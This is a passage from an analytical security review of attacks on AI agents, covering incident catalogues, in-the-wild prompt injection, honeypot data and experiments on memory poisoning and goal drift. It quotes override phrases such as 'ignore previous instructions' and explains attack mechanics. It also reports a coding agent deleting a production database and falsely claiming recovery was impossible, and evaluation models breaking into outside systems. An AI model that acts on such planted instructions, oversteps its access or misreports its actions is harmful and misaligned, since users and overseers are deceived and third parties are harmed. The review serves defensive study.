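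The same problem produces an apparent link between autonomy and harm. In those 336 records, 54% of the ones about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% of the ones about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. Greater autonomy may still be more dangerous, but establishing that from the registry would require knowing how many agents of each kind were in use.

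### Failures without an attacker

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check what the security benchmark InjecAgent leaves out. InjecAgent tests whether agents obey hostile instructions in tool responses. It combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to produce 1,054 cases.

The registry divides events among 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of system or component involved. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to the products they resemble, and so placed 434 cases under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents. The other nine surfaces, which include memory stores, skills and multi-agent systems, had none. The cases are also less varied than their number suggests, since the 434 browser cases are the same 62 attacks tried with seven tools.

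All 1,054 cases involve an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one. Some of these failures involved destructive commands, and in others an agent published something without being told to. To test for such failures, researchers would have to vary factors such as the agent's workload, permissions and stored state without adding hostile text.

The comparison needs adjusting because the registry's breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 failures involve physical autonomous machines without generative AI, which nobody would expect InjecAgent to cover. A generative system took the action itself in only 38 of the failures. That is still 11% of the 336 records of that kind, compared with none of InjecAgent's cases.

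InjecAgent is meant to test indirect prompt injection, so every case should have an attacker. The audit is more useful as a warning to companies that treat a good score as proof that an agent is safe than as a criticism of the benchmark. The audit covers only one benchmark, and Kumar and colleagues caution against setting priorities for new tests by counting records.

### Replit and EchoLeak

After Replit's coding agent deleted the database in July 2025, it told its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive then announced safeguards that included keeping development and production databases separate.

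The catalogues describe the damage differently. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, editors wrote that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data and that its false statement about recovery caused a delay. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The OECD generates these explanations when it adds an event, which may be why this entry, dated 19 July, omits the recovery. Kumar and colleagues code the event as realised harm, which is reasonable because a user lost access to real data. But a yes-or-no field cannot distinguish a loss that was reversed from one that ruined a company, and the registry's sources had too little information on reversibility to make that distinction.

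The registry codes EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences, including a filter for injected prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers who found the flaw told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The researchers published their findings on 11 June.

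The evidence that nobody was harmed is fairly good but incomplete. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that no attacker had obtained users' data. In the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", although it rated the potential technical impact as "total". Microsoft was in the best position to look for victims, but it also had an interest in finding none. The lack of a documented victim therefore does not prove that nobody used the flaw before the repair.

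A researcher's choice of catalogue could determine whether Replit's accident or EchoLeak seems more important. The AI Incident Database includes Replit's accident but would normally exclude a demonstration like EchoLeak. ATLAS covers attackers' techniques, so its scope includes EchoLeak but not Replit's accident.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet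 access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The earliest of these events happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Close monitoring can detect such activity much faster. In one of the further incidents OpenAI described, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the company's models when it detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour.

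These events are hard to classify. No outside attacker was involved, which suggests a failure with no adversary, but the models were following instructions to break into a target. A coder could also classify them as research tests that caused real harm. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, although it also criticises how far one model went. These accounts come from the developers themselves, and Anthropic was still arranging an outside review when it published its report.

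Unlike public catalogues, Anthropic's report also counts the runs without an incident. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Only someone with access to the developer's logs could have calculated that rate. It does not apply to ordinary use, because the models were told to attack and the tests ran without the usual safeguards.

The case also shows that a real intrusion by an AI agent can stay out of the public record until the developer investigates. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often this happens. These two may have been worse than average at noticing intruders, since the models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

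### Why slow manipulation may be missing

Catalogues built around events are poorly suited to recording long-horizon manipulation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that its incident-based method was biased towards acute and alarming cases. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce a single event that someone can report. Similarly, if an attacker gradually taught a purchasing agent to favour one supplier, each order might look reasonable and the attack would have no clear date.

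The AI Incident Database allows cases that unfold slowly. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a "traceable episode" and date it from the first known harm. Someone must still trace the episode, which may require months of logs. If the company kept records of the agent's actions but deleted the content the agent had read, investigators might see the bad orders but never find their cause.

A long delay also makes the evidence harder to interpret. By the time someone notices the supplier's prices, the company may have replaced the model, edited the agent's memory or lost the employee who set it up. Investigators could conclude only that the agent made poor choices, and a coder would then reasonably record the case as a failure with no adversary. Some of the registry's 92 failures could in principle have begun with such an attack, though there is no evidence that any did.

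Victims have reasons not to report an attack even when they work out what happened. The company would have to admit that it let an agent spend money for months without adequate supervision, and it might have to reveal confidential prompts and contracts to explain the attack. If the losses were small and spread over many orders, it might decide that reporting them was not worth the embarrassment.

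The records could also include slow manipulation that isn't labelled as such. Kumar and colleagues group events into eight families by how they began, such as indirect prompt injection, malicious components and misuse. None is specifically for gradual steering, and 113 records fall under "other". The fields they describe do not include the time between an attacker's first move and the harm, so counting the slow attacks would mean rereading the records.

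### Two readings of the absence

If someone were to reread the catalogued incidents and find no slow manipulation by a real attacker, one interpretation would be that such attacks happen and the catalogues miss them. At nearly every stage that Mengesha and colleagues describe, a slow attack is less likely than a fast one to be recorded. Neither of the two organisations reached by the intrusions in Anthropic's tests noticed them, even though those intrusions were fast.

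*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far unreported incidents could change a result. The same reasoning applies to an attack's share of incidents. If s is its share of recorded incidents and u is the fraction of all incidents that went unrecorded, its true share lies between (1 − u)s and (1 − u)s + u. For example, if a catalogue contains no cases of slow manipulation and half of all incidents went unrecorded, slow manipulation could account for anywhere from 0 to 50% of all incidents. The top of that range is implausible, but it cannot be ruled out from the catalogue alone.

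The other interpretation is that few attackers try slow manipulation, which takes patience and continued access. Microsoft's red team found that simple, quick methods often work. Agents with long-term memory are also recent, so attackers have had little time to learn to exploit them. Slow processes do enter the record when the harm is severe enough. Some of the suicides that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies followed thousands of messages, and the AI Incident Database contains cases of this kind. If slow manipulation of agents had caused many large thefts, some victims would probably have called the police, sued or told a journalist.

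How much the absence of slow campaigns from a catalogue proves depends on how many took place and how likely each was to be recorded. If each campaign had a 5% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, there would be a 36% chance that the catalogue contained none of 20 campaigns, and a less than 0.01% chance that it contained none of 200. If each had only a 1% chance, the catalogue would still contain none of the 200 about 13% of the time.

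If the catalogues record no slow attacks, that is therefore decent evidence against there having been hundreds with losses too large to hide, but weak evidence against a few dozen, or against any number of small ones that victims blamed on an agent's bad judgement.

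## What real attackers are seen doing, and how far papers run ahead of them

Researchers can fill some gaps in incident catalogues by watching attackers directly. They can set up decoys on the internet, search public text for instructions aimed at AI, and study the accounts of people who misuse AI services.

### Stolen access and ordinary software flaws

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is at least a little suspicious. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on your own computer. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked which models or software version the server had. Most prompts were also tests, such as a request to multiply 7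 by 8.

Many of the real attacks used methods older than language models. Attackers tried to read password files, reach internal services and install cryptocurrency miners. A few targeted the model itself. In 27 requests, for example, someone tried to change a model's standing instructions so it would ask its users for bitcoin.

Only 19 prompts tested the model's safety training, for example by asking for a drug recipe, while jailbreaks dominate the attack papers that Iyer and colleagues counted. This mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because visitors also made 501 attempts to download models whose safety training someone had already removed, and an attacker with one of those doesn't need a jailbreak.

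GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was looking for badly configured servers that would give access to commercial models. It says a second, smaller campaign probably came from security researchers or bug-bounty hunters, so some of the "attackers" in decoy data may also be writing the papers.

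Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what thieves do with such access. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole keys that let software use a paid AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for forgotten credentials.

Attackers therefore want computing power that someone else pays for, which is relevant to the neglected attacks that run up a service's costs. Papers on those attacks describe inputs designed to make a model write far too much, whereas the attackers seen here mostly looked for a way to use the model without paying.

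AI software has many ordinary flaws that attackers could use. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 publicly catalogued flaws in AI-related software in 2025, up 34.6% in a year. Flaws in agent software rose from 74 to 263. Where the type of flaw was known, the most common types were familiar from other web software. The count covers reported flaws and does not show how many of them attackers used.

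Honeypots miss attackers who target a particular victim, because those attackers have no reason to visit a decoy. Skilled attackers may also recognise the decoy and leave. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% when it did not.

The decoys that Elzer and colleagues built had no language model behind them, and even the more elaborate ones kept no memory of a visitor after 30 minutes of inactivity. They had no long-term memory to poison and no plan to alter, so an attacker could not have used them to try steering an agent for weeks. In 144 requests, visitors told the supposed model to remember a word and then asked for it back, probably to test its abilities.

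### Malicious packages and skills

There is much less direct evidence about malicious add-ons. The malicious email add-on postmark-mcp shows that such attacks happen. Girnus and colleagues found that catalogued flaws in the AI supply chain doubled from 26 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but a flaw in a package manager is not direct evidence of malicious packages.

The closest thing to a broad search is part of a study of GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) checked the introductory README files of the two million most popular projects for hidden text aimed at AI. They found two distinct attacks in four projects, since each attack also had a copy in a renamed project. In one, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction telling any language model to buy a cryptocurrency token. A search of 250,000 newly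 created projects found none.

Nakibly and Babo searched README files, which only describe the software. They did not examine source code or the instruction files that agents load, where someone would probably hide a malicious skill. The README figures therefore cannot show whether researchers give malicious packages and skills too much or too little attention.

### Instructions planted for AI to read

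There is better data on indirect prompt injection. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches, added pages from two internet-scanning services, and found 15,387 injections in total. More than half were meant to make the AI produce garbage, about 4,000 were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

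In April 2026 Google reported a similar search, which found many pranks, attempts at self-promotion and efforts to keep AI away. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages.

Searching for stock phrases is more likely to find crude attacks than subtle ones. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the AI's task outright, but many of the phrases they searched for were commands to do that. The search could have missed instructions worded as polite requests.

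In the main part of their study, Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead of particular words. They examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that the site hides from people but sends to agents. Language models narrowed the results, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. The reviewers found that only 32 of the 1,019 items the software had labelled as attacks were real attacks.

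The final count was 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Most of the other hidden text came from projects giving instructions to their own agents. Nineteen attacks tried to steal credentials, eight tried to forge an agent's decision, and sixteen tried to make an agent do something else for the attacker. Eleven of those sixteen came from one account and tried to get agents to endorse that account's projects before fixing a bug. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the agent first.

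Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. One small, fast model obeyed 8 of them, and the other four obeyed none. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test could not show whether an attacker would succeed after several steps or repeated attempts.

Security companies have also found attacks meant to make money. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found pages that told agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two scam campaigns documented by Zscaler, one of which posed as software documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten more examples found by Forcepoint, including attempts at fraud and key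 theft. All three companies sell security products, and finding a planted instruction does not show that any agent obeyed it.

None of these searches covers private email or company documents, where an attack on an office assistant would usually arrive. They also look for instructions, but a memory-poisoning attack may need only a false statement. For example, a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account contains no command to an AI, so neither a phrase search nor a search for hidden text would flag it.

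### AI as the attacker's tool

AI developers can see how criminals use their models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques, which is separate from ATLAS. About two thirds of the account holders used AI to develop malware, while 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts posing at least a medium risk on Anthropic's own scale rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

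The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Suspected state-sponsored hackers used Claude to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because Claude carried out many stages of the operation itself, while other attackers mostly used it as an assistant.

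This was an attack with AI, and the victims need not have used any AI at all, so the campaign isn't evidence about data poisoning or prompt injection. But an attack on the model helped make it possible. Anthropic said at the time that the hackers had jailbroken Claude, partly by dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Research on jailbreaks and on manipulation spread over many steps is relevant to that part of the campaign, while the break-ins that followed were misuse of the model.

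By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose notable cases for the report, so it cannot show how common such operations are.

Developers also see only their own services, so they miss criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers. They could also miss attacks on AI. If an honest customer's agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, the customer is the victim, so a search for abusive accounts may miss the attack.

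### From the first paper to criminal use

The dates in this table show how long indirect prompt injection took to move from research to crime. Nakibly and Babo cite the papers and most of the demonstrations listed.

| Date | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Simon Willison describes prompt injection against GPT-3 | Explanation of the weakness |
| 2023 | Greshake and co-authors publish on indirect injection in "real-world" applications | Research paper |
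| March 2025 | Pillar Security publishes an attack on two coding assistants through their rule files | Demonstration |
| May 2025 | Invariant Labs shows that a public bug report can make an agent leak private code | Demonstration |
| June 2025 | Researchers publish EchoLeak | Demonstration |
| October 2025 | Someone posts the earliest attack in the GitHub study | Attempt, motive unclear |
| December 2025 | Unit 42 reports a scam page with instructions for AI advertisement reviewers | Criminal attempt |

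A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, most of them invisible to people. Unit 42 called it the first reported attempt to trick an AI system that reviews advertisements, and knew of no confirmed success against one.

Of the cases here, it is the most likely to be the first documented criminal use of indirect prompt injection, though people had already used the method for smaller advantages, such as by hiding "hire me" instructions in a CV. If it was the first, criminals began using the method two to three years after the 2023 paper.

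Other claims to be first depend on what counts as an AI system. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* applies that label to the scanning campaign that GreyNoise found, but fraudsters were already fooling ID.me's face recognition, also an AI system, in 2020.

Researchers first described adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013. Thirteen years later, there are few confirmed cases of a criminal calculating one. Phishers do alter images to fool detectors, and the results are adversarial examples on a broad definition, but the ones that Apruzzese and colleagues examined relied on simple tricks. Researchers correctly predicted that criminals would want to fool detectors, but spent years on a method that criminals seldom needed.

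Researchers and criminals use much the same method for indirect prompt injection, because the attack is ordinary writing. It takes almost no effort to try, and every new agent that reads web pages or email is another possible target. Adversarial examples take more skill to compute, and a phisher can often get the same result by cropping a picture.

### When it is reasonable to run ahead of attackers

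The main objection to looking for blind spots this way is that researchers should anticipate attacks. If they waited for victims, defences would arrive too late, so a mismatch between papers and today's incidents may be a sign of foresight.

Indirect prompt injection supports this objection. Researchers surveying real attacks in 2023 would have found little reason to study it, but companies were about to give language models access to email, code and payments. Early work also gave defenders time. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak before the researchers published it, and four of the five models in the GitHub replay resisted every attack. Developers have trained models to resist injection, though no one can say how much of that resistance is due to the early papers.

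The objection is less convincing for later work on adversarial examples. Studying them made sense in 2013, when image classifiers were improving quickly and nobody knew how attackers would respond. Years later, evasion was still the most studied attack at the main security conferences, and most papers still tested a model on its own. Expecting criminals to catch up one day is a poor reason to keep testing models alone instead of the full systems they are part of.

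Criminals more likely stayed away because they had easier ways to attack than because research had made systems harder to attack. Most of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed lacked the tools to secure their machine learning, so better defences are unlikely to be the main explanation.

Some work on adversarial examples is still justified even if attacks stay rare. A successful attack on a car or a weapon could kill people, and a small chance of that may be worth preparing for. The research has also taught people how neural networks fail, which is useful even if criminals never exploit those failures. But a paper justified only by what it teaches should be judged by what it explains about the model, and can't also claim to address an urgent criminal threat.

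Studying an attack that attackers aren't yet using is justified as foresight when companies are starting to give attackers the access it requires, the attack offers something that simpler methods don't, and defences would take a long time to build. If attackers have had that access for years and keep choosing something simpler, while new papers repeat the old assumptions, foresight has become an excuse for working on a fashionable topic. A prediction that "attackers will do this eventually" can't be tested unless the researcher can name evidence that would change their mind.

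Even a good forecast of an attack doesn't justify an unlimited number of papers on it. To use invented figures, suppose an attack has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million. If the first few papers would prevent a tenth of that expected loss, they are worth $100,000 together. If the 400th paper would prevent only another 0.01% of it, that paper is worth $100. A threat can therefore deserve research even after further papers on it have stopped being worthwhile.

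The objection also can't defend the present distribution of papers by itself, because it applies to every attack that nobody has seen yet. The searches and honeypots described here found no campaign of slow manipulation against an agent, but they were very unlikely to detect one. If foresight justifies work on unseen attacks, it justifies work on slow manipulation too. Agents with long-term memory are becoming more common, which meets the first condition. Experiments are needed to test whether slow manipulation achieves anything that a single hidden sentence cannot.

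Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, particularly when we already know how both turned out. In 2016, three years after the first papers, adversarial examples might have looked as urgent as prompt injection did in 2026. The conditions above would be more convincing if researchers applied them to several new attacks now and checked the results in five years.

### Whether publication helps attackers

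Research on attacks that aren't yet in use might help attackers adopt them, and publishing ordinary software flaws clearly can help attackers. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports that visitors to its decoys exploited some flaws within a day of their publication. One visitor to the decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran named models after flaw catalogue numbers, some of which did not exist, which suggests that at least some attackers use published lists carelessly.

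New ways of manipulating a model seem to spread more slowly. Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale. Invisible characters are common in published demonstrations, but Nakibly and Babo found them in only one of the 107 README files that contained hidden text for AI, and that text was a request to praise a contributor, not an attack.

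There are signs of change. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. The GitHub attacks also followed published demonstrations against similar coding agents, but this does not prove that the attackers copied them. The targets included well-known projects that an attacker could have chosen independently, and six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to show that an attack works.

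Ready-made tools probably help attackers more than papers do, because downloading a working program spares them most of the work that a paper leaves to the reader. Anthropic says that free hacking frameworks now reproduce much of the system behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Models improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the frameworks contributed to the spread of such attacks.

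This gives researchers more reason to withhold working attack code than the discovery of a weakness. They can also delay publication when a company can fix the flaw, as the EchoLeak researchers did. Prompt injection in general has no fix date to wait for, so keeping quiet about it would leave defenders uninformed for as long as the weakness lasts.

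## Experiments on manipulating AI agents over many steps and sessions

Nobody has documented a criminal manipulating an AI agent over weeks, so most of the evidence about this threat comes from experiments. Those experiments have to show that the manipulation works on agents like the ones companies use, and that spreading an attack out is worth the extra effort for the attacker.

### Steps, sessions and spread

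Researchers use "long-horizon" to describe several kinds of attack. An attack may take many steps within one task, as when a series of misleading web pages leads a shopping agent to the wrong product. It may persist after the session ends, usually because the agent has saved something false in its memory. Or it may spread from one agent to others through messages or shared memory.

Baek and colleagues treat these as separate test conditions. A 20-step attack may leave nothing behind when the task ends, while one email can plant a note that an agent still uses a year later. Most of the experiments cover many steps or persistence. The 2024 study Agent Smith covers spread, with a jailbreak that passed from agent to agent, but the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

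### How planted content leads to action

A memory poisoning attack has to succeed at four stages. First, the purchasing agent has to read a forged notice about a supplier's bank account. Its memory system then has to save the claim. Some systems keep whole conversations, while others use a language model to pick out facts, and the model may drop the claim or restate it without its source. Weeks later, when someone asks the agent to pay the supplier, the system has to find the claim among everything it has saved, usually by looking for text similar to the request. Finally, the agent has to rely on the claim instead of ignoring it or checking with the supplier.

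If the agent has read the notice, the chance that the attack succeeds is

P(saved) × P(recalled if saved) × P(acted on if recalled).

If an attack required three successive steps with success rates of 90%, 50% and 40%, it would succeed 18% of the time, but a paper could truthfully report an "injection success rate" of 90%.

A poisoned memory can also produce copies of itself. If a false note leads an agent to pay the wrong account and the agent saves a record of the payment, its memory then holds both the note and a precedent for paying that account again. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports such copies in all five memory systems tested. Deleting the original note would leave the copies in place.

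An agent's goal can drift within a single task, even without long-term memory. The agent judges each step partly by what it concluded earlier, and the user's original request becomes harder to find as the history grows. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes how an attacker can exploit this by changing the standard the agent uses to judge its progress. Suppose a user wants the cheapest suitable printer. The agent reads on one page that it should include the cost of ink, which is sensible. It then finds ink costs that favour one brand on a second page, and a warning on a third that cheaper printers soon need replacing. The agent buys an expensive printer, even though each step follows reasonably from the one before.

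Harmless steps can also add up to a leak. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions from company databases. They warn that permitted queries can together reveal something that no single query would. For example, suppose the average salary in a department of ten is $60,000, and the average without one employee is $58,000. Together, these figures show that the excluded employee earns $78,000.

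In experiments, an agent's goals can drift even without a carefully planned attack. Arike and colleagues found in *Technical Report* (2025) that every agent they tested drifted under pressure towards a competing goal, and drifted further if it had first spent longer pursuing an intermediate goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation, and most of the newer models kept to their goal under direct pressure. But they often abandoned it when they took over from a weaker agent and could read the history of how that agent had drifted. A company that starts a task with a cheap model and finishes it with a better one could pass the drift on to the better model.

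### AgentLAB's tests

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test all five attack families that they consider long-horizon. They built 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, such as an online shop and an office workspace. Two of the families have a malicious user, who either talks the agent into a harmful task over several turns (intent hijacking) or breaks the task into actions that look innocent (tool chaining). In the other three, the user is honest and the attacker controls only content that the agent reads. These are objective drifting, which shifts the agent's goal; task injection, which adds a harmful task to the user's own; and memory poisoning.

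One language model planned each attack, and a second, with its safety training removed, carried it out and revised it as the agent responded. A third judged whether the attack had worked. The limit was between 5 and 20 turns, depending on the family, so "long" here means a longer task rather than a campaign lasting weeks.

| Attack family | Qwen-3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3 | Claude-4.5 |
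|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 78.1% | 74.0% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | 96.3% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | 92.2% | 79.2% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 93.1% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 48.0% | 63.3% | 34.6% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| Average | 81.5% | 78.1% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 53.7% | 28.9% |

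Jiang and colleagues print an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five rates average 60.2%. The other averages are correct.

The averages combine attacks by an agent's own user with attacks by outsiders. Intent hijacking and tool chaining are attacks by the user, so they matter to a company whose customers might abuse its agent, but they don't show that an outsider can manipulate someone else's agent. For the three attack families in which the user is honest, the average falls to 49% for GPT-5.1 and 15% for Claude-4.5, but is still 74% for GPT-4o.

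Jiang and colleagues tested whether spreading an attack out helps by comparing task injection with a single planted message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. Task injection raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1. The rate barely changed on Gemini-3, and Claude-4.5 resisted both attacks every time.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the longer attack had several turns and could adapt, while the single message was fixed. If repeated attempts were independent, two tries against GPT-4o, each with a 62.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 86% of the time, more often than the long attack did. For GPT-5.1, five tries at 2.1% each would succeed at least once 10% of the time, about half as often as the long attack. A model that refuses a message once will probably refuse it again, so repeating the message would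 do worse than these figures. The GPT-5.1 results therefore suggest that the extra steps helped, but the GPT-4o results don't show whether they did. A better control would give the one-message attacker the same number of attempts and revisions.

Jiang and colleagues also tried defences designed for one-shot attacks and concluded that they do not reliably stop longer ones. That is fair, but some helped a great deal. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions in the content an agent reads cut objective drifting on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%, and task injection on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. It helped much less against memory poisoning, which may need no instruction. On GPT-5.1, memory poisoning fell only from 51.3% to 38.5%.

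*ROPE* (2026) reran AgentLAB's task-injection cases on three other models, where the attack succeeded 71.0%, 69.8% and 28.7% of the time. A defence that tracks where each value in an action came from reduced all three rates to zero. The attacker can spread an instruction over an inbox, a calendar and a file, but the bank account in the final payment still comes from untrusted content. So a defender can sometimes stop a long attack without recognising that it is happening. Tracking sources is harder when the agent uses memory, because a summary may keep a claim and lose the record of its source.

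### Whether the extra steps matter

Many of the turns in multi-turn chatbot jailbreaks are unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks, deleted the earliest messages and sent the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to achieve as much as the original attack. AgentLAB's intent hijacking is modeled on X-Teaming, one of the methods they tested.

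The attacker may still have needed the deleted turns to work out the shorter attack. But keeping the early turns can make an attack less likely to succeed. When Wei and colleagues continued X-Teaming attacks that had failed, restarting from a shortened history raised the success rate by an average of 17.4 percentage points across six models, compared with 8.8 points for continuing the full conversation.

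There is also evidence that models give fewer safe responses as conversations get longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a language model played a user who kept pressing for harmful answers. Three open-weight models gave safe responses 85–100% of the time on the first turn, 38–61% by turn 11 and 15–44% by turn 101. The rate would have stayed roughly level if each turn were a fresh attempt of the same quality, so either the conversation history made the models less safe or the simulated user got better at asking. The experiment used only two harmful prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

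An attack with more steps also has more chances to fail. If an attack has five stages and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 33% of the time. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier attacks that divide a malicious goal among many stages for this weakness. They built a benchmark of 120 malicious tasks, nearly all of which need at least five tool calls, to test an attack that combines a planted user prompt with planted tool content.

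Attackers can make a long attack more reliable by adapting it as the agent works. *AgentDoG2* reports nearly doubling the success rate with an attacker that plans around the most important steps in a task, watches the agent's progress and tries again after failures. AgentLAB's attacker also revises its attack in response to the agent. But somebody who plants a web page usually cannot see what a stranger's agent does next, so both experiments are weaker evidence about this kind of attacker than about one who can watch the agent.

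### AgentPoison and MINJA

AgentPoison showed in 2024 that poisoned memories could control an agent, but the attacker had to write directly to the agent's memory, and the later request had to contain a trigger. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack with neither requirement.

In MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared by all users. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to write false records, such as ones linking one patient to another patient's data. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the wrong person. The attack persists across users and sessions, but it involves only one agent.

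Dong and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o that handled health records, online shopping and general questions. They reported that 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, which the agent could then save. The attack then changed the agent's reasoning on 76.8% of later queries about the victim, with averages ranging from 57% to 99% across set-ups.

With one hospital database, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of legitimate queries rose from 25 to 100. With the shopping agent, it stayed above 96%.

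Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a health-record agent and got much weaker results. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient, success fell to 7% on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama. The Llama agent still accepted the poisoned content almost every time, so a nearly perfect injection rate does not mean the attack will succeed.

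The retest used only one pair of patients and two attacking queries, compared with the usual 15 in the original, although raising the number of queries from two to four made little difference. It still exposes a weakness in the original design. The legitimate queries that Dong and colleagues added never concerned the victim, so they gave the agent few relevant alternatives to the false records, whereas an agent in a real hospital would probably have many.

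### Attacks through emails and documents

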